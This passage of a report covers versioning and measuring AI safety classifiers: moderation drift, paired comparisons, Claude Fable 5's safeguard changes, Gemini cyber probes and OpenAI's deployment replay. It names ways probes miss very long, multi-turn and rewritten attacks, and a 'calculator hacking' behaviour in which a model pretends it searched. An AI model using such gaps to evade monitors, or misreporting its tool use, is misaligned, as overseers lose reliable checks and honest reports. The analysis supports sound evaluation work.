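Hartmann and colleagues point out that developers can call OpenAI's moderation service, another free alternative, by the name "omni-moderation-latest", and that OpenAI may change the model behind that name. OpenAI does label versions, and has published accuracy figures for one called omni-moderation-2024-09-26. But a paper that records only the "latest" name does not show which version produced its results. Hartmann and colleagues did not rescore old text to check whether OpenAI's scores have changed, so this is a warning about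 what could happen.

An update announcement may not tell customers what changed. In *Minor ML Update*, Merchia (2026) told customers of Moveworks, which sells AI assistants to companies, that an improved toxicity filter would make moderation "more reliable and consistent". The notice gives no error rates or version number, although a later reply points to more detail elsewhere. Three groups of customers received the filter on 20, 22 and 24 April, so during the rollout the same message could have received different verdicts depending on the customer's group. A customer who compared flag rates (the share of messages flagged) for March and May would be comparing results from two different filters.

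Language models that grade other models' answers have the same weakness when they run on a company's servers. Pozzobon and colleagues give the same warning about any such model that changes without notice, and cite a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) of how ChatGPT's behaviour changed over time. If a laboratory grades one model in January and its successor in June, an update to the grading model in between can make the successor look safer or more dangerous than it is.

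Downloading the judge solves part of this, because the file stays the same until someone replaces it. But guard models and other language-model judges also follow a written policy or grading prompt, and Hartmann and colleagues observe that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked models. Small edits can make a large difference, as the experiment with twelve grading prompts in the first section showed. If a team rewords its prompt between two evaluations and keeps the old results, the second bracket in the equation above returns, even though the judge itself has not changed.

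## How should a change to a classifier be recorded and measured?

When a classifier's score changes, the classifier, the test or both may have changed. To find out which, someone has to repeat the earlier test exactly, which depends on what the original testers wrote down.

### The record of a repeatable claim

Suppose the company behind a health chatbot announces that its updated classifier is "96% accurate, with a third fewer false positives". The table shows this claim next to a full record of the same test.

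| | Bare claim | Complete record |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | "Updated" | Version 2.4, compared with version 2.3 |
| Scoring date | – | 3 March 2026 for both versions |
| Policy | – | Health policy of 12 January 2026, full text attached |
| Prompt | – | Grading prompt 3, full text attached |
| Threshold | – | 0.7 for both versions, chosen before the test |
| Input length | – | First 4,000 tokens only, which shortened 12 prompts |
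| Test set | – | Version 5, with 2,000 harmless and 500 harmful prompts |
| False positives | "A third fewer" | 40 of 2,000 (version 2.3: 60) |
| Recall | – | 440 of 500 (version 2.3: 450) |
| Accuracy | 96% | 2,400 of 2,500 (version 2.3: 2,390) |
| Raw verdicts | – | One line per prompt, with its label and both versions' scores and verdicts |

Everything in the bare claim is true, but only the record shows that recall fell from 90% to 88%.

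The record should include the input length limit, which is easy to overlook. Many classifiers can read only a limited number of tokens, and a testing program may cut longer texts without warning. If the harmful part comes after the cut, the classifier never receives it. Raising the limit could then improve recall without any change to the model. The test set also needs a version number, because its owners may correct labels or add prompts.

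With the raw verdicts, other people can leave out prompts whose labels they dispute and compare two versions prompt by prompt. If the file includes scores, they can also try other thresholds. If a provider does not disclose a classifier's version, the date of scoring is the best substitute. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to give that date for every model they evaluate, and to release the scored text whenever they can.

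Software can do some of this automatically. The program described in OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* takes a file in which every test item has an identifier and an expected verdict. It saves the result for each item in a folder named after the date and time of the run. The classifier's settings come from a separate file. The guide does not list a copy of that file among the outputs, so testers should save one themselves.

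If the product sends flagged requests to another model, the record also has to state how the testers scored those requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives an example from Vals AI, a company that tests language models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged ones, but 56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

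*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test of the same model, is a nearly complete record. The tester asked 120 multiple-choice questions from eight academic subjects, and the classifier blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology. The write-up gives the exact prompt and the client program's version, and lists files with every question and outcome. It also says that the classifier can change independently of the model. But the write-up doesn't give a classifier version or a scoring date, so readers can't match the result to a particular state of the classifier.

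A classifier's verdicts can change within days. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after Fable 5's launch but received a normal answer soon afterwards. One question is weak evidence that the classifier was updated, since a borderline verdict might vary by chance. A dated record of verdicts on a hundred questions would have allowed a proper check.

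### Control sets

A benchmark that adds models over several years needs a way to notice when its classifier has changed. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set, which is a fixed collection of texts that the maintainers score repeatedly. It works as follows:

1. The maintainers score the control set and save the results.
2. Each time they add a model to the benchmark, they score the control set again.
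3. If the results match, they score the new model's text and add it to the table.
4. If the results have moved, they rescore the stored text of every earlier model. Where they cannot rescore a model, they mark its result as outdated or remove it.

This would have told HELM's maintainers that Perspective had changed before they added new scores to a table of old ones.

Comparing the control set item by item is safer than comparing averages. If the classifier starts flagging ten texts after an update and stops flagging ten others, the flag rate stays the same. Some classifiers also give slightly different scores to the same text, so scoring the set twice on the same day shows how much variation to expect without an update.

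A small control set can miss a small change. If an update alters the verdict on 1% of texts, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. With 300 texts, the chance falls to 5%. The set must also cover every subject the classifier handles, because a set of only hacking questions would not reveal an update to the biology rules. Texts that score close to the threshold are especially useful, since their verdicts are likely to change first.

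A control set shows that a classifier has changed, but determining whether it has improved requires correct labels and a direct comparison of the two versions.

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

The choice of prompts can affect a flag rate far more than an update does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that around Fable 5's launch, about 8% of tasks in one collection of tests fell back to Opus 4.8. The model refused about 35% of tasks in another, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. If a tester measured the old version on one of these collections and the new version on another, the difference between the collections would obscure any effect of the update.

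In the health chatbot's record, both versions of the classifier judged the same 2,000 harmless prompts. The old version flagged 60 and the new one 40, a net drop of 20 errors. The raw verdicts show that more than 20 verdicts changed, because the new version also flagged some prompts that the old one had passed.

| | New version flags | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 25 | 35 |
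| Old version passes | 15 | 1,925 |

The update fixed 35 false positives and introduced 15 new ones.

McNemar's test uses only the 50 prompts on which the versions disagree to estimate how easily chance could produce such an uneven split. If the two versions had the same false positive rate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either version, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of 15 or fewer heads in 50 tosses is 0.33%. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.0066, which is good evidence that the new version has a lower false positive rate on prompts of this kind.

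There is also a quick approximation:

(35 − 15)² ÷ (35 + 15) = 400 ÷ 50 = 8.0

Any result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

If the company had tested each version on a different 2,000 prompts, the same totals of 60 and 40 would have given a p-value of about 0.04. The paired test is more sensitive here because neither version can benefit from receiving easier prompts. But its result depends on how the totals came about:

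| Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Old total | New total | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0.000002 |
| 35 | 15 | 60 | 40 | 0.007 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0.06 |

If a company publishes only the totals, readers cannot tell which row applies.

Someone still has to read the 15 new errors, because McNemar's test only counts them. If the 35 fixed prompts covered many subjects but 12 of the 15 new errors were questions from people with diabetes about insulin doses, the update would have made the chatbot better on average but much worse for those people. Some of the 15 prompts might instead have had the wrong label, in which case the new version was right to flag them. If the test prompts resemble real ones, 15 in 2,000 means 7,500 newly flagged prompts in every million harmless ones.

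The harmful prompts need the same comparison. Suppose the new version caught 4 that the old one had missed, but missed 14 that the old one had caught. That accounts for the fall in the number caught from 450 to 440. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03, so recall has probably fallen too.

Raising the old version's threshold would also have reduced both false positives and recall. To check whether retraining did more than that, the company can use the saved scores to find the threshold at which the old version also flags 40 harmless prompts. If the old version catches more than 440 harmful prompts at that threshold, the company would have done better to keep it and raise the threshold.

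### Claude Fable 5's launch and its wide safety margin

The biology update mentioned in the first section was one of several changes to Claude Fable 5's safeguards in 2026. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Flagged requests, including most of those about biology and chemistry, went to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

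That figure does not include the number of sessions or the number of requests in each. If each session contained 20 requests, flagged independently, a 5% rate per session would mean the classifiers flagged about 0.26% of requests. Anthropic called the figure "early data" and published it on launch day, so it probably came mostly from use before the general release. The figure also does not show how many flags were mistakes or how unevenly they fell across users. For example, a biologist could have had a fallback in almost every session even if most other users had none.

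Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the blocking was so broad because classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests. The company therefore also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign, so a harmful request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk material.

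In biology, legitimate and dangerous work can look alike. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose developers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. It also argues that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

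These are reasonable arguments for a wide margin, but a wide margin makes false positives harder to count. A school biology question is harmless, yet a classifier that blocked such a question in June was doing roughly what Anthropic intended. Evaluators could label these prompts separately from harmless prompts outside the margin. Readers could then see how many false positives came from the policy and how many from the classifier's mistakes.

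Users complained within a day. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported that Claude was refusing customers' harmless questions. In IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz describes triggering the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. These accounts show what kinds of mistake occurred but not how often, since people rarely post about the questions that Claude answered normally.

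### An invisible safeguard becomes visible

At launch, Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard that deliberately weakened the model's answers when it detected requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). After AI researchers protested, the company apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

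Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company believed it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

The invisible version was much harder to evaluate from outside. A tester could not count its flags, and a poor answer about training a language model might have come from either the safeguard or the model's own limits. The 0.03% estimate does not solve this problem, because Anthropic did not say how it reached the figure or how many of the affected requests were legitimate. It also gave no matching figure for the visible version, although it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

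The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, describes the switch in an entry dated 11 June and lists the passages that the company rewrote. A researcher can tell from this that tests from before and after the switch involved different safeguards. The changelog would be more useful if it also gave test results for both sets of safeguards.

### The July and August updates

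On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and restored it on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. The company says this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

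To judge the 99%, a reader would need to know how many attempts Anthropic made and how many of the same attempts the old classifier blocked. By the rule of three, even a test with no failures would need about 300 independent attempts to support a claim of 99%. Anthropic also trained the new classifier specifically to block this technique. A high score on it is therefore what you would expect, and does not show how well the classifier detects other attacks. Anthropic gives no figure for the extra false positives, so nobody outside can work out what the improvement cost programmers. (Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards, but the announcement gives only their overall verdict.)

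The August biology update went in the other direction. Anthropic reported about 85% fewer fallbacks, but that figure is hard to interpret without the number of fallbacks before the update or the change in recall. Suppose the old version produced 1,000 fallbacks, of which 100 were on requests that Anthropic still wants to block. The 150 fallbacks left after an 85% cut could include all 100 of those requests or none of them. Anthropic says the classifier still generally triggers on dangerous content, which makes it unlikely that none are included, but recall could still have fallen substantially.

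The update included new rules, so it also changed what counts as a mistake. Some of the 85% may come from no longer trying to block certain questions, and some from recognising harmless ones more accurately. Anthropic could separate the two effects by scoring both versions of the classifier on the same prompts, under both the old and the new rules.

A record of a classifier change should name the platform as well as the date. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* dates the biology classifier's update to 6 August in the company's own apps and on its developer platform, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services "to follow". For a while, the name "Fable 5" may therefore have covered two biology classifiers, and two customers who tested it on 7 August could have got different results because they used different providers.

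Outsiders could have tested the update themselves by repeating the 120 academic questions. An 85% cut would reduce the 43 blocked questions to six or seven. Exam questions are not typical of what users ask, so a different result would not disprove Anthropic's figure, but the test would show which kinds of question the update unblocked.

Later releases have the same gaps. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, as Axios reported, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Anthropic says the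 safeguards are as robust as before, but the article gives no recall figures.

The August and November figures can be combined only if Fable 5.1 flagged as much biology as the updated Fable 5 and Anthropic used similar requests in both tests. In that case, a cut of 85% followed by one of 40% would leave 9% of the original biology fallbacks (0.15 × 0.60). Anthropic has not published a common test set or raw verdicts that would let anyone check these assumptions.

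The error rates also affect what customers pay. According to its help page, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, including those blocked by the biology classifier. One reason it gives is that false positive rates are lowest in these categories, as of September 2026, but the page does not give the rates.

### Would version records help attackers?

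A company might refuse to keep or publish version records because attackers could use them. That risk is a strong reason not to let customers choose an old version. If Anthropic had kept its June cybersecurity classifier available after 1 July, anyone who knew the reported technique could have selected that version and kept using it. A classifier that never changes also gives attackers unlimited time to find its weaknesses.

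But a version label and a date reveal only that the classifier changed on a certain day. They do not let anyone run the old version, and attackers can already detect a change by resending a request that used to fail. Anthropic has announced when it changed its biology safeguards and which kinds of question would now get through. Adding a label such as "biology classifier 3" would reveal very little more and let researchers check whether two tests had measured the same classifier.

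The threshold, the detailed policy and the raw verdicts on harmful prompts are more sensitive parts of a full record, because they could help an attacker work out what the classifier misses. A company could reasonably share these only with evaluators it trusts, and publish the label, date, test set size and error counts.

A developer can also keep an old classifier for measurement without connecting it to a model that answers requests. Each time it updates the classifier, it would run both versions on the same private test set and publish the four counts from the paired table, separately for harmless and harmful prompts. Outsiders would learn how many verdicts changed in each direction, but not which prompts they changed on.

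Announcing a change immediately could still do harm during an active attack, because attackers who saw a new label might realize that the company had detected them. In that case the company could publish the label and date a few weeks later. Researchers who had recorded when they ran their tests could still work out which version they had tested.

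## How can a test resemble deployment before release?

A paired comparison shows which version of a classifier does better on the test prompts. It predicts performance in use only if those prompts resemble what users send, and researchers call a difference between the two distribution shift. A developer can't sample a new product's traffic before release, but it often has traffic from an earlier version or a similar product. It can label a random sample of that traffic, build separate test sets that each reproduce one difference between the laboratory and real use, or replay old conversations with the new model. (Shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic without acting on it, has to wait until there is live traffic.)

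### A random sample of one day's tweets

Researchers often collect hate speech datasets by searching for abusive words, because random posts contain so little hate. *HateDay* (Tonneau, 2025) instead uses random samples of all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022. It has 12 samples of 20,000 tweets each, eight for languages such as Arabic, Turkish and English, and four for countries. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

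Publicly available hate speech models did far worse on these tweets than on the usual tests. Functional tests, in the last row, are short invented posts that each check one ability.

| Test material | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Random tweets (HateDay) | 9.4% |
| Academic datasets | 40% |
| Functional tests | 87.2% |

The main cause Tonneau identifies is that the models failed to distinguish offensive posts from hateful ones. A tweet can be full of swearing without attacking anyone for their religion or ethnicity. Academic datasets also concentrate on different groups from those most often attacked on Twitter, and performance varied widely between languages.

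Confusing offensive tweets with hateful ones can greatly reduce a classifier's precision, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose a sample of 20,000 tweets contains 140 hateful tweets (0.7%) and another 1,000 that are offensive but not hateful. A classifier that flags 80% of the hateful tweets, half of the offensive ones and 0.5% of the rest produces 112 correct flags and 594 false ones, a precision of 16%. If it flagged only 5% of the offensive tweets, its precision would be 44% with the same recall. On an academic dataset with few offensive posts among its harmless examples, the two versions would score almost the same.

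Tonneau concludes that the public models available in 2024 are unsuitable for automatic moderation of hate speech, and that a platform using them could remove most of the hate only with a lot of human review. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) audits four newer language models as hate speech classifiers, but with a functional test called HateCheck, so it can't show whether they would do better on random tweets.

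### How much of the drop comes from rarity?

Average precision depends on prevalence, so the gap between the three averages doesn't by itself show that the models are much worse at recognising real hate than textbook examples. A classifier that assigns random scores has an average precision about equal to the share of hateful posts, which is 0.7% on HateDay. The models' 9.4% is therefore about 13 times what random scores would achieve.

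Random guessing gets a much higher average precision on functional tests. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports that HateCheck has 3,728 English cases and that 325 of its hateful templates appear once for each of seven groups. At least 2,275 cases (61%) are therefore hateful, so random scores would have an average precision of at least 61%.

A simple model shows how much rarity alone could lower average precision. Suppose a classifier's scores for hateful and harmless posts form two bell curves of equal width, with averages 1.54 standard deviations apart. Its ROC area is 0.86 at any prevalence, but its average precision is about 9% if 0.7% of posts are hateful and about 90% if 61% are. These figures are close to the HateDay and functional test results, respectively, although the classifier's ability to rank posts is the same in both cases.

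This imaginary classifier would reach an average precision of 40% on a set with about 6.5% hate. Datasets collected by searching for abusive words usually contain more hate than that. If the academic datasets did too, the real models may have ranked posts less accurately on them than on HateDay. This is plausible because such searches also find many offensive posts that aren't hateful, while most random tweets are easy to recognise as harmless. The calculation shows only that the three averages aren't enough to answer the question, because real scores don't follow neat bell curves and the published figures are averages over several languages.

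Two calculations would help separate the effect of rarity from that of worse ranking. The first compares ROC areas, which don't depend on prevalence. The second gives the harmless academic posts more weight until the hateful ones make up 0.7% of the total, then recalculates average precision. In a dataset with 20% hate, for instance, each harmless post would count about 35 times. If the result was still well above 9.4%, the models ranked random tweets less well.

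Even these calculations would mix easy harmless posts with difficult ones. Reporting separate false positive rates for offensive posts and for all other posts would show directly how often the models misclassify offensive posts as hateful.

A moderator has to deal with the low figure whatever its cause. Hate is rare on Twitter, so most flags from such models would be wrong even if the models ranked tweets as well as they ranked test cases. A random sample reflects that rarity automatically, which is its main advantage over a test set whose designers choose the proportion of hate.

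Annotators labelling a random sample spend nearly all their time on harmless posts. Each sample of 20,000 tweets required 60,000 judgements to find about 140 hateful ones. If a classifier caught 80% of those, the 95% interval for its recall would run from about 73% to 86%. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 posts, a sample of the same size would contain about two examples, and finding 140 would take 1.4 million posts. A random sample can give a precise false positive rate for almost any classifier, but a useful recall figure only when the harm is fairly common.

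### One test set for each difference

In their study of activation probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble the everyday work of security professionals. Such requests are too rare in ordinary chatbot traffic for a random sample to contain many, so the researchers built separate test sets, each differing from the training data in a known way.

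The table shows which kinds of input were used to train the probes, choose thresholds (validation) and test the result. No prompt appears in more than one of the three splits.

| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
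| Very long ordinary prompts | No | No | Yes |
| **Harmful** | | | |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | No | No | Yes |

Even where the table has three yeses, the training, validation and test data differed. The ordinary prompts included real user traffic with personal information removed. This traffic came from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. None of the ordinary validation prompts were about coding, while all of the ordinary test prompts were.

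The hard negatives included requests to explain a famous data breach or to review code for vulnerabilities. Security experts selected and labelled the short ones. The multi-turn ones were synthetic conversations that discussed security without becoming malicious. In the matching attacks, the malicious purpose emerged only over several turns.

The very long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. The team made the harmless ones by surrounding a real coding question with the contents of several public code repositories. The harmful ones contained a short attack request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository.

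Choosing thresholds on different data is a strict and realistic test, because a deployer has to set a threshold before seeing the new traffic. However, the paper's main table marks the long, multi-turn, jailbreak and rewritten prompts as unused in validation, while an appendix lists validation samples for them. If those samples helped to set thresholds, the test was easier than it appears.

### A weighted error that counts ordinary users most

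Nine test sets produce nine error rates, and a threshold that lowers some will raise others. Kramár and colleagues combined them into a single weighted average:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) ÷ sum of weights

They set each threshold to minimise this figure on the validation data, and then calculated it again on the test data to compare classifiers. Here is the calculation, with the weights given in the first section, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model that they instructed to act as a classifier:

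| Type of error | Error rates on the test sets | Weight for each set | Weight × rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary prompts | 0.3%, 0.7% | 50 | 50.0 |
| False positives, hard negatives | 14.09%, 19.67% | 2 | 67.5 |
| Missed attacks | 8.58%, 6.06%, 13.51%, 8.74%, 20.65% | 5 | 287.7 |

The last column adds up to 405.2. The weights add up to 129 (two sets at 50, two at 2 and five at 5), so the weighted error is 405.2 ÷ 129 = 3.14%.

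The paper gives 2.04% for the same model. That figure results from a weight of 2 for missed attacks instead of 5, since (50.0 + 67.5 + 115.1) ÷ 114 = 2.04%. The same substitution reproduces the paper's totals for other classifiers, so the published comparison apparently did not use the published weights. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from second place to fourth.

The weights also imply how many false flags one missed attack is worth. With the published weights, raising the miss rate by one percentage point on every attack set counts as much as raising the false positive rate by 0.25 points on both ordinary sets. In a million exchanges that include 100 attacks, this makes one more missed attack equal to 2,500 more false flags, or 1,000 if misses have a weight of 2. If attacks were 100 times more common, the same weights would make each missed attack equal to far fewer false flags.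 A deployer that borrows the weights should therefore check them against its own estimate of how common attacks are.

Kramár and colleagues raised the weight for misses once, from 1 to 5, because the original weighting led to very high miss rates. They also published the earlier results, which show that classifiers with the same weighted error can have very different miss rates. Under the earlier weighting, an ordinary attention probe (described below) and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a weighted error of 0.94%, but the probe missed 92% of the very long attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13%.

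### Which classifiers failed on very long inputs?

The individual error rates are more informative. This table compares several probe designs with two language models. All the probes except the one marked "long training" learned only from shorter inputs.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
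| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, long training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A test with only short prompts would have made the first five probes look almost equally good. On long prompts, the linear probe missed nearly every attack and the MultiMax probe flagged most of the harmless prompts.

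Both failures come from how each probe combines its scores for individual tokens. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. The request on its own averages 5. Inside a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still averages over the whole input, and the weights did not prevent the problem.

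A MultiMax probe instead takes the highest token score from each of several scoring units, called heads, and adds these scores. This keeps surrounding text from diluting a high score. But a long prompt contains hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, and a few unusual ones are enough to produce a high total.

The rolling attention probe takes a weighted average of the token scores in each ten-token window and uses the highest average. In the simple example, with equal weights, a window inside the harmful request still averages 5. A single harmless token that scores 5 raises its window's average only to −0.4, because the other nine tokens score −1. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their later experiments.

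Training an attention probe on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The AlphaEvolve probe came from an automated search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code and kept the best versions. The search scored candidates partly on long prompts, so long inputs were less new to this design than to the others.

The team removed 1,711 of its 2,147 long attack prompts to avoid contaminating the test, because the same requests were in the short training data. Most of the published miss rates are consistent with a test of 231 long attack prompts. If the test was that size, the rolling attention probe's 3.0% miss rate is 7 misses, with a 95% interval from about 1.5% to 6%. This is too few prompts to show reliably that the probe catches more long attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but enough to easily distinguish either from a probe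 that misses 88% or 99%.

### The shifts that nobody solved

No classifier did best on every test set. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of the rewritten ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%. One linear probe, which uses the highest value of a running average, missed only 5% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

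More multi-turn training data might help, since the paper lists only 41 multi-turn attacks among its 3,175 training prompts. The classifier's failures on rewritten attacks may be harder to fix. A second model checked that Gemini's answers to these attacks were still harmful, so that rewriting an attack into an innocent question would not count as a success. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the classifier.

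Combining two classifiers gave a slightly lower weighted error than using either alone. The rolling attention probe passed the prompts it was least certain about, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the error bars are wide and overlap. The paper also says that one of its probes outperforms all the language models, but its main results put Gemini 2.5 Flash first, at 2.04%, and that probe at 2.50%. It is safer to call the best probes comparable to the language models than better.

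Google used the findings when it added probes to Gemini, but the paper gives no error rates from live use. The test sets alone could not have predicted those rates, because they measure how a classifier handles a long prompt or a multi-turn attack, not how many users will send one. They also cover only the differences the team thought of, mostly one at a time.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

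Real conversations can supply the missing frequencies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses them to forecast a new model's behaviour:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
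3. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
4. Use a language model as a grader to label each response for every type of misbehaviour.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The forecast is about the new model's responses, which safety classifiers grade, but developers could use the same method to test an output classifier. A new model may answer in a different style, and replaying conversations would show how the classifier handles that style before any user sees it.

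Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The graders looked for 20 types of misbehaviour, including hateful content, encouragement of self-harm and lying about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its predictions and statistical tests before the release. It later improved the method and registered new predictions after the release but before looking at the outcomes.

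One comparison tested replay against OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. Both methods were used to predict whether each type of disallowed content would become more or less common in the next release. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times. Prompts chosen because an old model failed on them were a poor guide to how often a new model would fail in ordinary use.

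Replay did not clearly beat the much simpler forecast that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer for 11 of the 20 types, but its average score on the registered measure was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and for only 3 of the 9 that changed less, but a developer doesn't know before release which types will change that much.

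The evidence is also weaker than the registration suggests. After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found and corrected two mistakes in their figures for the competing forecasts, and both corrections made replay look worse. The p-value for replay's advantage over Challenging Prompts rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and they say the corrected result should not count as confirmatory.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

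Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Assuming no change from the previous model would have given a prediction of 11.0.

A forecast can fail because users' conversations have changed or because the replay differs technically from the live product. To separate the two, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations matched real use, any difference in the results came from the replay. Such differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated responses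 differently from the live product, which they have since corrected.

Changes in traffic still affect the results. For a typical type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the system's instructions may explain part of this. The team therefore suggests replaying the most recent conversations. The variation is also a reason to be cautious about single-day samples, such as HateDay's.

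Replay is harder when the model acts as an agent, because its next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving the new model the recorded results of the old model's tool calls and checking whether it reaches the same verdict. This takes few resources, but the recorded results are of little use if the new model makes different calls.

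OpenAI used a language model to simulate the tools. In a test on its employees' coding sessions, another model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information. The error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

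Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the material from conventional tests as tests, compared to 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. A similar check could show whether any test set resembles real traffic. If a model can easily separate a classifier's test prompts from users' prompts, the test may be missing something that matters, although the model could also be detecting a harmless difference in formatting.

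### An accurate forecast can still count the wrong things

The same graders produced both the forecasts and the rates measured after release. If a grader wrongly flags certain harmless responses, it will do so before and after release, so the two figures can match even though both are too high.

This matters most for rare harms. The grader for extremist content flagged 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. If it wrongly flagged 3 in every 100,000 harmless responses, about two thirds of those flags would be false, and a forecast of 4.6 would still look exact. OpenAI says it had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but the forecasting study does not give their error rates. To measure the real rate of misbehaviour, people would have to check a sample of responses, including some that the grader passed.

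Very rare harms may not appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including it. They suggest sampling more of the conversations in which serious failures are likely, then correcting the estimated rates for the unequal sampling. That would help only if some of the old conversations could trigger the failure. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, users may never have asked for it, and the developer would have to write test prompts for it.

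## What can be measured on live traffic, and what stays hidden?

In shadow deployment, a developer runs a new classifier on users' real conversations before letting it block anything. This directly measures how often the classifier flags ordinary traffic, which a test set can only predict, but it reveals much less about the harm the classifier misses.

### Shadow deployment, step by step

1. The developer fixes the new classifier's version, policy and threshold.
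2. The product sends the classifier a copy of each exchange. Users notice nothing, because the existing safeguards still decide what to block.
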